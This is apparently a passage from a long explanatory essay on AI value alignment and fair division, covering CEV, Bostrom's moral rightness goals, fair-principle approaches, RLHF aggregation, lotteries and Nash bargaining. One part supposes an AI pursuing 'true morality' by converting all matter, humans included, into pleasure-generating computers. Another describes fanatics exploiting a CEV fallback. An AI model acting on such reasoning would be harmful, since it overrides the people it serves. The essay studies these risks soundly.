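An AI that extrapolated total preferences and then combined them would face the same problem within each person. Ruth's total preference already mixes how she would vote as a mother with how she would vote as a citizen, and the proportions differ from person to person. Selfish people would therefore add mostly their own interests to the total, while conscientious people would add more of everyone's.

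Better information would not correct this, since neither Alma nor Bruno has made a mistake. The total would give her 3.33 units however long they reflected, as long as they still cared about the same things. Harsanyi's theory already included something very similar to extrapolation, and he still needed to exclude malice afterwards.

CEV's coherence test is not a plain sum, so these exact shares would not apply to it. But under any rule that favors outcomes with many supporters, Bruno's dinner has two supporters and Alma's has one, unless the rule discounts her support for him. A test that makes outcomes easier to block than to bring about might protect Alma from the worst results, but only if she objects strongly enough on her own behalf, which generous people may not do.

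Dworkin relied on rights partly because a ballot does not show how much of a vote is personal and how much is external. An AI that modelled people in detail might do better than a ballot by separating Ruth's belief in the lottery from her hope for Mia, or a man's dislike of noise from his dislike of the neighbours. Its designers would still have to tell it which parts to count and for what purpose. It would also have to sort them before adding, because a generous Alma and a spiteful Bruno lead to the same ranking of every division, and nobody could tell from the ranking which of them had caused it.

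## Should an AI serve what is right or what people want overall?

Anyone who sorts people's preferences before adding them up needs a moral view to sort them by. It might seem simpler to skip the preferences and tell the AI to do what is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared this goal with two others in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

- Moral rightness: the AI does whatever is morally right.
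- CEV: the AI does what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on.
- Moral permissibility: among the actions that morality permits, the AI takes the one that humanity's CEV would favour.

With any of these goals, the AI would work out what is right, or what people would want after long reflection, so the programmers wouldn't need to know. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would do this better than we can. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong about ethics. Earlier generations also made moral mistakes that now seem obvious, such as burning cats for entertainment in sixteenth-century Paris. Bostrom thought we were probably making grave moral mistakes too, and a programmer who wrote today's beliefs into a superintelligence might make those mistakes permanent.

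Suppose an AI runs the egg farms near Farah's town. It can keep the hens in cages, let them roam, or close the farms. Even after reflection, most people would prefer cheap eggs from caged hens to more expensive eggs from free hens, and would prefer either to no eggs. Too few people object to the cages to prevent their use. The AI's choice then depends on its goal and on which ethical view is true.

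| The AI's goal | If morality only forbids cages | If morality requires closing the farms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rightness | Lets the hens roam or closes the farms | Closes the farms |
| CEV | Keeps the cages | Keeps the cages |
| Moral permissibility | Lets the hens roam | Closes the farms |

Moral permissibility works like moral rightness if morality permits only one option, and like CEV if morality rules out very little. When several options are equally acceptable morally, moral rightness gives the AI no guidance, but under moral permissibility the AI chooses among them according to what people want.

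In the hospital, all three goals would probably lead to a random draw. Ruth and Daniel both think a draw is right, and under CEV their hopes for their own children would cancel out. The choice of goal matters most when people want the same thing and it is wrong.

### When people want the wrong thing

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI. Some humans are sociopaths or sadists, and our moral record suggests that an AI that served our preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. Reflecting on our preferences might not improve them enough. Bostrom wondered whether moral goodness is so rare in human nature that an AI could refine that nature and still end up with little good.

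An AI that aimed at what is right would do the right thing even if people's extrapolated volitions were cruel. It would also spare its designers some awkward decisions. To build CEV, they must decide how much agreement the AI needs, how easily a majority can overrule a minority, and what sort of company the extrapolated people should grow up in. They must also decide whether to extrapolate the volitions of fetuses, people with severe dementia, animals and digital minds. If the goal were moral rightness, the AI would only have to find out how it ought to treat them.

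Anyone the designers leave out of CEV depends on the kindness of those they include, and Bostrom pointed out that the need for broad agreement makes this worse. Suppose 60% of people want to ban painful experiments on digital minds and 40% want to continue them. If 60% is not enough, the AI does nothing and the experiments go on. Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something might help the digital minds, but the 40% could reply that the AI would be imposing the ban.

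Bradley and Saad (2025) say in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration. An AI that perfectly served human wants would not threaten humans, but it would treat other AI systems well only if enough humans wanted it to.

### Why people might not want a perfectly moral AI

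One reason to have an AI serve what people want is that there may be no moral truth for it to find. Bostrom suggested telling the AI to fall back on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in that case, or to shut itself down.

Even if there is a moral truth, we may be unable to recognise it. In an example Dale and Saad adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill. De Lazari-Radek and Singer used such an argument only against egoism, but other philosophers use them against all moral beliefs. Dale and Saad point out that we can't escape the broad version by telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever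 it is, because we also rely on a moral judgment when we choose that instruction.

Evolution also shaped Ruth's love for Mia, but love is not a belief about moral facts, so learning where it came from does not show that she is mistaken. An AI could therefore still find out what people want even if we had no reason to trust any moral belief. But "an AI ought to give people what they want" is itself a moral belief, so the broad argument would undermine it too.

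Bostrom worried mainly that the true morality might be terrible for us. Suppose the right action is always whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Human brains are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so an AI that did what was right might turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into computers that generated pleasant experiences. We would lose our lives, along with the far longer and richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could have given us. Restricting the AI to morally permissible actions would not save us, because on this theory only the best action is permissible.

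Many other ethical theories forbid killing people for the sake of a larger total. But the designers would have to switch the AI on before they knew which theory was true, and even one of these theories might disappoint Ruth. Morality may permit parents to favour their own children, but the AI isn't Mia's parent. An AI that did what was right for *it* to do might treat Mia like every other child, unless morality also allowed it to act on Ruth's behalf.

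People can also deserve a share of the future without being altruists. A hospital treats a patient because he is ill, whether or not he cares about the other patients. CEV likewise gives selfish people a say. Bostrom thought that spreading influence this widely would make people less likely to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. He imagined a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association, who would hate each other's utopias. Both might accept CEV, since each believes that everyone would join their side if they knew more and thought more clearly.

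This reason for accepting CEV works better for moral disagreements than for personal ones. Ruth does not expect Daniel to start hoping that Mia will win, however much he learns. She might still accept CEV because it gives her an equal say, but someone who already had more than an equal say would have less reason to accept it. Bostrom recognised that a selfish group could gain by keeping others out, and might claim that whoever paid for the AI deserved to own the result. He thought this claim was probably false, because the project would have put everyone in danger and only a stake in the benefits could adequately compensate them.

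### Keeping one galaxy

Bostrom suggested a compromise. If pleasure was all that mattered morally, the AI could leave the Milky Way for us and fill the rest of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, with pleasure.

Let m again be the weight that a person gives to morality, and 1 − m the weight of what they want for themselves. Suppose the moral score of an outcome is the fraction of galaxies devoted to pleasure, and the personal score is 1 if we keep our galaxy and 0 if we don't. Giving up everything then scores m. Keeping one galaxy out of a hundred billion scores

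m(1 − 10⁻¹¹) + (1 − m).

Keeping the galaxy is the preferred option unless m is above roughly 0.99999999999, so someone who wants the compromise may still care enormously about morality. Bostrom said he was inclined to want it himself, and accepted that this meant not putting morality first unconditionally.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) discussed moral rightness in a series of blog posts on the book. A commenter in *Superintelligence 24*, an online reading group's discussion, was shocked, taking his view to be that we would be monsters to ask for even one galaxy. The calculation does obscure the fact that the pleasure that could have filled our galaxy is just as great whether or not other galaxies exist. If it would be wrong to keep the Milky Way when it was the only galaxy, it is hard to see why the existence of a hundred billion more would make it right.

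The commenter replied, mostly on practical grounds, that we might still be unsure about morality after the AI had thought about it for a long time, and that people may be more likely to build the AI correctly if they can keep something for themselves. Bostrom similarly argued that a slightly worse goal could be better to promote if more people would accept it. For example, if a plan that takes everything has a 1% chance of success and a plan that spares one galaxy has a 50% chance, the second would do about fifty times as much good in expectation.

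Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do whatever we would have had most reason to ask it to do, which would leave the AI to decide between morality and our own wants. But some philosophers think that everyone always has most reason to do what is morally best. If they are right, this instruction amounts to telling the AI to do what is morally right, and it carries the same danger. If moral reasons are not always the strongest, as Hooker reluctantly concluded, the AI might let us keep the galaxy.

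### What users would ask for

Bostrom was choosing a goal for one extremely powerful AI. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, instead asked what would happen if engineers learned to make AIs that reliably do what their users want. He predicted people would use them mainly for their own consumption. Such AIs would have roughly the same effect as a huge increase in wealth, and people spend most of their wealth on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, voluntary gifts and charity made up only 3.1% of the median American household's spending.

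Barnett didn't think selfishness was always bad. If everyone is rich and spends money on themselves, that may be no worse than everyone spending it on each other. He was more worried about beings who have no money to spend. Many people dislike the suffering of farm animals but eat meat anyway, because they care more about eating it than about preventing the suffering. If AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, their owners would face the same temptation.

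One commenter replied that people would probably run out of selfish things to want once they were rich enough. Barnett answered that we are much richer than our ancestors and not obviously more generous. The commenter worried more about bad philosophy than selfishness, and preferred to improve people's moral reasoning before making them less selfish. This order is reasonable if people act on their moral conclusions, but Barnett doubted that moral reasoning had changed history as much as ordinary economic forces.

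Another commenter imagined a library with a book on every alignment problem, where readers might borrow the one on becoming a quadrillionaire and leave the one on doing the most good. The commenter also worried that researchers might write the book on doing good too late, or never, because they were busy making AIs follow instructions.

People might also want AIs to restrain them. One participant suggested that you might happily buy an AI that tricked you into keeping to your exercise plan, and that a society might build one to restrict everyone's selfishness for the sake of their grandchildren. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that your volition should include only the desires you want included. But Bonnefon's respondents admired cars that sacrificed their passengers and still opposed a law requiring them, so people may be reluctant to promise collectively to be less selfish.

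The 3.1% figure is weak evidence of how selfish people are, and Barnett acknowledged that it does not fully measure altruism. It leaves out taxes, for example, which pay for schools and hospitals that strangers use. It also describes what people do now, whereas CEV concerns what they would want after reflection. Barnett answered that most consumers have little interest in changing their preferences through philosophy, and that their actual preferences will shape the future. Forethought has similar doubts about whether people will reflect.

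His distinction between alignment and moral achievement holds even if his prediction is wrong, because an AI can do exactly what a cruel user wants. One participant proposed treating the gap between the goals people have and the goals they ought to have as a separate alignment problem, alongside writing down a designer's goals correctly and getting an AI to pursue what the designer wrote.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

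An AI could also follow principles that people with different moral views and interests could all accept as fair. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argued that the main task for theorists is to find such principles, not to discover the true morality.

Gabriel first distinguished six things that an AI might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A smoker who says "get me some cigarettes" gives an instruction, and her intention is to have her usual brand. She buys them every week, so her revealed preference is to smoke. Her ideal preference, the one she would have with full information, is to stop, which would also be in her interest. Her values may include a belief that nobody should smoke near children. Gabriel favoured principles that combine these elements, because an AI that served only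 one of them would neglect the others.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), criticise two common views of what AI should aim at. One is that it should follow human intentions, and the other is that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both give too little guidance when an AI's actions affect several people. For instance, a landlord might ask an AI to write a letter raising his tenant's rent. A persuasive letter would help the landlord and could be honest, but whether it harms the tenant depends on what she is entitled to.

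Gabriel and Keeling also think that these answers have the wrong kind of justification. An AI affects people who disagree about what is valuable, and its behaviour has to be justifiable to them. Telling the tenant that the AI did what the landlord intended isn't enough. Gabriel and Keeling think the AI should follow principles that come from a fair process.

The title of their paper describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims, and a claim differs from a want. Ruth desperately wants Mia to have the dose, but Mia's claim is to an equal chance of getting it. That claim is no stronger if Ruth loves her more or if more relatives arrive at the hospital. An orphan has the same claim as Mia, even if nobody hopes he gets the dose. So an AI that weighed claims instead of wants would not count anyone twice.

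It would still need a moral view, since fairness is a moral idea. But people can agree about a fair procedure without agreeing on the rest of ethics. A utilitarian might favour the draw because it prevents bribery and ill feeling, a Kantian because it respects both children equally, and Ruth because she can't think of anything fairer.

### A different job for each AI

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by criticising the common "preferentist" approach, which treats people as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences and aims to make AI satisfy one person's preferences, or everybody's added together. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers that builds on their criticism, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

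Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that researchers often add up preferences without asking what kind they have collected. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy an AI that could write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may show what would increase their immediate welfare, but not what they think best all things considered, since the company never mentioned the law or the writers. A company that cared about the writers' claims might give the writers a veto, however many users wanted the stories.

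The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train a model to produce the kind those people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this method in effect combines people's rankings by a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an answer points according to its place in each ranking. With two answers, the one more people prefer wins, however strongly the others object. If eight raters slightly prefer a joke and two find it deeply insulting, the joke wins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom a harm would affect most, who may also know more about it.

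Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not want one powerful AI to maximise everybody's preferences, even if someone could measure them. Such an AI would face the same calculation problems as a central planner. Developers who need investors and answer to national governments would also have little incentive to make it impartial, and whoever built it might impose their own values on everyone. They would prefer many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on.

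This makes it less important to choose once and for all between morality and wants. A lawyer works for one client and a judge for none, but both follow rules that people can accept without knowing which side they will be on. Ruth's AI assistant could likewise find the best specialist for Mia and help Ruth ask for a second opinion, while the hospital's system ran the draw. The assistant would favor Mia, as Ruth wants, but would refuse to help Ruth steal the dose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant respects other people's values as well as the user's, and might refuse a request to harm someone directly.

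Dale and Saad also think that what an AI should aim for may depend on what it can do. It may be fine for a personal assistant to follow your preferences if it can significantly affect only you. An AI that could shape humanity's future should not follow one person's preferences. But many decisions lie between these cases, and thousands of assistants that each follow their own user's preferences could together have effects that no single assistant could. If every parent's assistant found a way to move their child up the same waiting list, the list would no longer be fair, even though no assistant had stolen anything.

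Developers already combine users' wants with moral limits. Barnett observed that the major AI companies seemed to call a system aligned if it did what users wanted while respecting moral norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters often judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they would like for themselves. They conclude that developers are aligning AI with standards for a good assistant, even when developers describe the work as alignment with human preferences.

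Anthropic's "Soul Document" for its Claude models is a more explicit attempt to state standards in words. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a forum post, interprets it as a pointer to human morality. The post argues that a language model trained on trillions of words already understands many cultures' versions of morality, so a fairly short text can direct it to the right part of what it knows. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2014 that an AI with a general command of language might understand "morally right" well enough to look for actions that fit. But such a text still has to specify what the AI should do where cultures' moralities differ.

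### What a fair process needs before it starts

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that even experts in ethics would not all agree on any list of values. It adds that the people who compare answers are typically not such experts, and may reward an answer for its confident tone or neat formatting. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov conclude that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fail to give an AI's answers enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about a moral question. More raters would not solve this problem. If 51 people out of 100 approve of assisted dying, the other 49 have still not heard a reason to change their minds.

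People also cannot all negotiate about everything an AI does. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Sydney Levine, Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and others, proposes that AI should approximate the agreement people would reach if they had enough time. People already take such shortcuts. For example, a nurse can follow the hospital's rule about lotteries instead of calling a meeting of parents each time, and deliberate carefully only when the rule doesn't fit.

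The result also depends on what sort of agreement the AI imitates. Suppose Alma and Bruno can share ten units of food if they cooperate, but without a deal Alma would have four and Bruno none. If they split the six-unit gain from cooperating equally, Alma ends up with seven and Bruno with three. If neither knew which of them they would be, they would probably choose five each. The first agreement gives Alma more because she would have more without a deal, which may have nothing to do with what she deserves. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, propose a version of Levine's approach that centres on impartial deliberation.

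*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that a fair procedure can still endorse terrible values if its participants hold them. The 80% in Yudkowsky's example might negotiate politely and agree that anybody may torture the beings in their own computers. The paper therefore proposes setting a moral floor before any negotiation starts, and acknowledges that this would rule out a vast array of actual human preferences.

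A floor of this kind is a limited version of Bostrom's moral permissibility proposal. People may agree on a few prohibitions more easily than on a complete set of values, so disagreement among experts is a weaker objection to a floor than to a complete set. But whoever sets the floor has to act on a moral view before the negotiators can approve that view, and the beings with the most to gain from the floor may be unable to take part in the negotiation.

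Even a fair process with a good floor would have to handle claims of different strengths. *Aligned* parties might agree that Mia and Tom should have equal chances when they are equally ill. They might then face a third child who is half as likely to die without the drug. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk at the AI & Humanity Lab, applies the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness to AI and argues that we should respect claims in proportion to their strength. A draw could do this by giving the third child a smaller chance than the other two.

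## What must still be divided when everyone accepts the same ethics?

If everyone in the hospital agreed on every question of ethics, there would still be one dose of the drug and two children who need it. Ruth and Daniel may be able to use their shared ethics to choose between Mia and Tom, but they still can't cure both children. Some philosophers think a good enough ethics would determine everyone's share, so that people would only have to accept it. Others think reasonable people might find no division that they all have to accept.

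### Why there is anything to divide

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that people have rules of justice because their generosity is limited and nature provides less than they want. He imagined a world so rich that everybody has whatever they could desire without working for it, and thought its inhabitants would have no use for rules about property. He thought the same of people who cared about everyone else as much as about themselves.

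John Rawls called the conditions that give rise to such rules the circumstances of justice. The main ones are moderate scarcity, where there is enough to make cooperation worthwhile but too little for everyone's plans, and limited concern for other people's plans. Rawls compared justice to physical courage, which nobody would need if there were no threat of injury or death. Both conditions remain after Ruth and Daniel agree about the lottery, because the drug is still scarce and each parent still cares more about one child than the other.

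Hume also wrote that if people naturally pursued the public interest "with a hearty affection", they would never have thought of restraining each other by rules. Estlund (2016) argues in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?* that justice might still have a place among morally perfect people. People can settle a conflict by following a rule because someone will punish them if they break it, a convention because most others follow it, or a standard they have made their own, whatever anyone else does. If Ruth and Daniel were alone with the dose and nobody would ever find out what they did, they might still draw lots because both wanted to be fair. Nobody would need to force them, but the draw would still be just and grabbing the dose unjust, because they would still want different results.

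### Would angels need a government?

In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, Kavka (1995) disputes James Madison's claim in *The Federalist* that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Kavka's angels sincerely try to do what is right, but they are fallible, so they can reach different conclusions about what justice requires.

*Why not anarchism?* (Brennan and Freiman, 2022) sets out Kavka's argument in order to reply to it. Some angels would rather compromise than prolong a dispute, while others will settle only on their own terms because they care more about some other moral principle than about peaceful compromise. When the two kinds meet, the uncompromising angel gets her way. Kavka assumed that people tend to adopt whatever disposition succeeds, so over time nearly everyone becomes uncompromising and disputes never end. A government could end them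 by enforcing a settlement, because each side could then trust the other to keep to the terms it disliked.

This outcome depends on how bad a deadlock is. Suppose two angels disagree over something worth 10. Two compromisers get 5 each, while an uncompromising angel takes all 10 from a compromiser, who gets 0. If two uncompromising angels deadlock and get 1 each, refusing to compromise is always the more successful policy. But if they fight and end up at −5 each, a compromiser who gives way does better than they do, so compromisers will not die out. Kavka also considered "avengers", modelled on the animals Richard Dawkins called grudgers, which help others but not those who have cheated them. He thought a population might swing between avengers and uncompromising angels over the very long run.

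Brennan and Freiman doubt that people who trample over everyone else to get their way are angels at all. They also note that baseball players and their teams already use private arbitrators to settle honest disagreements about salaries. Kavka's reply to the arbitration proposal was that angels who care about something more than keeping agreements would either refuse to promise to accept the arbitrator's decision or break the promise. Brennan and Freiman answer that the same angels would be the most eager to take control of a government, so creating one might only move the fight to elections. When it is unclear which arrangement would work better, they prefer the one without coercion.

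Gaus (2016) sees a deeper problem. He argues that a society could not achieve real justice unless its members were prepared to depart from their own conscientious judgments of justice.

Kavka's argument is mainly about people who disagree about justice, so it applies only in part to people who share an ethics. He noted that angels may disagree about how a principle applies to a specific case. Ruth and Daniel might both believe in equal chances for equally ill children but disagree about whether Mia's weak kidneys make her more ill than Tom. If they agreed about this too, neither would have a moral reason to reject the draw. A parent who refused to compromise would then be acting wrongly, unless the ethics they shared permitted people to hold out for their own side.

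People who accept the same ethics can still have a lot to settle. They may have equal claims to something they can't split, or their ethics may permit several outcomes. Each may also know their own needs better than anyone else does, or they may not trust each other to keep to what they decide.

### Equal claims to one thing

Drawing lots seems fair when two people have equal claims, but it is hard to explain why. If giving the dose to Mia would do as much good as giving it to Tom, then on a utilitarian calculation a draw is no better than giving it to whichever child is nearer the door. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi's theory in 1967. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, also argued that utilitarianism cannot adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice.

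On Broome's theory, a claim is a duty owed to the person who would receive the good, and fairness requires treating equal claims equally. *Treating Broome Fairly*, by Piller, explains that the only perfectly fair way to treat Mia and Tom would be to give the dose to neither. A draw is second best because it gives them equal chances, though only one child gets the dose. The hospital should still hold a draw because saving a child matters more than the loss of fairness.

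Benefits do not always outweigh fairness. Piller imagines children who can't agree on a family outing. Offered a lottery, they might say they would rather stay at home than see a brother or sister win. On Broome's theory, their objection has some merit. Yet benefits can outweigh even the fairness of a lottery. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) holds that if you can save either one person or five others, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but you should save the five without tossing it.

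When claims are unequal, Broome recommends a weighted lottery. If Mia and Tom have equal claims and a third child's claim is half as strong, their chances should be 40%, 40% and 20%. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) discusses critics who find such lotteries unacceptable. One worry is that the dose might go to the third child, who has the weakest claim.

People can accept Broome's whole theory and still not know what to do, because it doesn't specify what people have claims to. The two patients aged 25 and 65 who need the last ventilator have equal claims if each has a claim to medical treatment. If each has a claim to a reasonably long life, the younger patient's claim is stronger, as Piller points out. Two people who both said "treat equal claims equally" might disagree about what the patients have a claim to, and discover that they agreed less about ethics than they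 had thought.

The juice example from Arbital also ends in a coin flip, but the coin only decides between juices that one person likes and the other doesn't mind. Suppose Ann likes apple and tomato juice and doesn't mind grape, while Bill likes grape, doesn't mind apple, and hates tomato. You would exclude tomato and toss a coin between apple and grape. If Ann likes tomato far more than apple, she may ask why Bill's dislike should count so heavily. The toss is fair to both of them only if it was fair to exclude tomato.

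### More than one just arrangement

Sometimes morality permits several arrangements and people have to pick one. Rogers writes in *Government Is Not a Necessary Evil* that even people who had never sinned would need to coordinate, because no side of the road is the morally correct one to drive on. People can be indifferent between left and right as long as everyone drives on the same side.

Property is different, because people have a stake in which rules their society picks. Estlund thinks a great many systems of property would be equally just. If a change makes one system less just, a second change can often make up for it, producing another just system. Some acts may be wrong under all of these systems, but others become just or unjust only once people have settled on one.

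Suppose a village can share its stream either by household or by the size of each family's fields, and both rules are just under the ethics that all the villagers accept. A large family with a small field would be better off under the first rule, and a couple with a large field under the second. They can argue for different rules without either side making a moral mistake. Once the village has chosen, the losers have suffered no injustice, though they would still have preferred the other rule.

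### Twelve hours of treatment

Agnes and Boris have each broken a leg and are equally immobile. A physiotherapist has twelve hours to divide between them. Each hour improves Agnes's mobility by 1 point and Boris's by 2, because his leg responds faster. Three simple rules for dividing the hours give very different results.

| Rule | Hours for Agnes | Hours for Boris | Benefit to Agnes | Benefit to Boris |
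|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | 0 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Equal hours | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal benefit | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Agnes and Boris both believe that they matter equally, and each rule is a plausible way to act on that belief. Under the first, a point of mobility counts the same whoever gains it. The second gives them the same treatment, and the third leaves them equally mobile. Boris would do best under the first rule and Agnes under the third. If they are honest, they may notice that the rule each finds most convincing is also the one that helps them most.

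Agnes and Boris could choose a rule at random. If all three rules were equally likely, Agnes could expect a benefit of 4.67 and Boris 14.67. But if they first excluded the largest-total rule as unfair to Agnes, she could expect 7 and he 10. They would therefore have opposed interests in which rules the lottery includes.

### Needs that other people can't see

The physiotherapist also has to know how much each hour helps. Suppose she can't measure this and has to ask. Under the equal-benefit rule, Boris could claim to gain only 1 point an hour. She would then give them six hours each, and his real benefit would be 12 instead of 8. Under the largest-total rule, Agnes could claim to gain 3 points an hour and receive all twelve hours. Neither gains by lying under the equal-hours rule, because it ignores what they say. This is a good reason to use it among people who may lie, but it doesn't help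 someone who really needs more.

If their ethics fully motivated Agnes and Boris, they would not lie, but neither would know from it how the other's leg felt. Babcock's bargainers misjudged what was fair even when they had nothing to gain by it, so an honest report can still favour the person making it.

Prices can reveal some of what people know about themselves. Brennan and Freiman imagine that your neighbour's woodworking keeps you from napping in your hammock. You could offer to pay her to take up oil painting instead. If the nap matters more to you than woodworking does to her, you should be able to offer enough to persuade her. But a poor person who desperately needs sleep might offer less than a rich person who only mildly wants it. Someone also has to decide whether you must pay for quiet or she must pay to make noise. Brennan and Freiman accept that either of you could complain of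 unfairness, and expect ideally just people to correct any real injustice by sharing voluntarily.

### Trusting others to do their part

Rawls thought that even people who were all moved by the same sense of justice would need a government to enforce some rules. They would be willing to do their share if enough others did, but they might not know whether others would. In Brennan and Freiman's example, Virginians are happy to pay extra for hybrid cars as long as Arizonans buy them too. If neither group can check on the other, both may keep their old cars.

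Brennan and Freiman suggest a contract that could solve this without force. Suppose that draining a meadow costs $100,000 and the organisers ask people to pledge $100 each. If they raise too little, everyone who pledged gets the $100 back plus a $10 bonus. If they raise enough, each contributor gets a drained meadow that is worth more than $100 to them. Someone who expects the plan to fail therefore has a reason to sign, and so does someone whose signature might make it succeed.

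The difficult case is someone who expects enough other people to sign and could enjoy the meadow for nothing. Brennan and Freiman reply that just people don't want a free ride. They also think that in a society where everyone was just, people would come to know that about each other, much as we know that everyone is mortal. That comparison seems too hopeful, because we see other people die, but nobody could see whether the participants in the coin experiments reported their tosses honestly.

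### What happens if they don't agree?

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict or recommend the result of a bargain. It starts from a fallback, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. If Agnes's benefit from a deal is a and Boris's is b, and their fallbacks are p and q, Nash's solution is the deal that maximises

(a − p)(b − q).

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The result must not waste anything, and it must treat people alike if their positions are alike. It must not depend on the units we use to measure each person's benefit. And if we remove some options but keep the one the rule selected, the rule must select it again.

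Suppose the physiotherapist will go elsewhere if Agnes and Boris can't agree, so both fallbacks are 0. If Agnes gets h hours, the product is h × 2(12 − h). It is highest when h is 6, so Agnes's benefit is 6 and Boris's is 12. Now suppose Boris has already booked six of the hours and will keep them if the talks fail. His fallback is worth 12, and the product becomes h × (12 − 2h). This is highest when h is 3, so Agnes's benefit is 3 and Boris's is 18. In effect, Boris keeps his six hours and they split the other six equally.

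| If they don't agree | Fallbacks (Agnes, Boris) | Benefit to Agnes | Benefit to Boris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets any treatment | 0, 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Boris keeps six hours | 0, 12 | 3 | 18 |
| Agnes keeps six hours | 6, 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Boris injures Agnes's leg again | −6, 0 | 3 | 18 |

Boris gets the same result by threatening to injure Agnes as by holding an honest booking, provided she believes him and carrying out the threat would leave him no worse off. Nash's formula uses only the size of the fallbacks, not how people came by them, which most of us think matters a great deal. We might let Boris keep the hours if he had been first in the queue, but not if he had bribed the receptionist, and we would not let him gain anything from the threat. So to choose a fallback, Agnes and Boris must agree on what each may keep, and what each may do to the other, if the talks fail.

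Leaving resources where they are also favors some people over others. A commenter on Arbital's page imagines becoming dictator of the world and wanting to treat people decently. The dictator could divide all resources equally among living people or leave everything where it is, and the commenter thinks people would justifiably object to either choice. If everyone then used the chosen division as the starting point for bargaining, a rich person would want to start from present holdings and a poor person from equal shares.

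### A dictator chosen by chance

In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a bad fallback for when bargaining fails could do enormous harm. One version of CEV imagines a parliament where delegates representing every person bargain over what the AI will do. The delegates must act as though a lottery will decide the vote, so that a group with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of getting its way completely. The AI would not really choose this way, but the lottery serves as the fallback in the bargaining, which is like threatening to pick a dictator at random.

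This would be harmless for Agnes and Boris, because an even chance of receiving all twelve hours is worth 6 to her and 12 to him, the same as equal hours. Thomas Cederborg pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the same thing would be disastrous if a few people wanted to hurt everyone else. He imagined fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. Everyone else's delegates would agree to a lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the worst one.

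Arbital now includes a note from 2023 in which Yudkowsky accepts this point. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If we count heaven as 1 and getting nothing as 0, an ordinary person's fallback is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

That is worse than nothing, so ordinary people would rather give the 1% all the world's resources than take the risk. A smaller group could do the same if it wanted something worse. A group with 0.1% of the votes would need a hell just over 999 times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg thought a clever AI could always imagine something more horrible. Forbidding bluffing wouldn't help, because the fanatics mean what they say.

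Cederborg argued that the designers couldn't simply drop the random vote, because any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. He proposed instead that a preference about a particular person should count only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if the person would approve of counting it. This would remove the fanatics' threat, but it would also require distinguishing preferences that are about someone from preferences that merely affect them. For example, a neighbour who wants the last available house may not be thinking about you, but you will have nowhere to live if he gets it.

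The fanatics don't share an ethics with the people they want to punish. People who did share one would probably agree that nobody may profit from a threat of torture. But they would have to apply that rule before bargaining began, when they chose what happens if bargaining fails. If the fallback were to let a randomly chosen person dictate the outcome, bargaining would not produce the rule.

### Can bargaining supply the ethics?

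David Gauthier tried to derive fair shares from the interests of people who do not start with a shared morality. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that rational bargainers would compare their concessions, meaning the fraction of their largest possible gain that each gives up, and that the best deal makes the largest concession as small as possible. With nothing booked, Agnes could gain at most 12 and Boris at most 24. If each gets six hours, each gives up half. Any other division would make one of them give up more than half, so Gauthier's rule gives the same division as Nash's. The two rules also agree when Boris has six hours booked.

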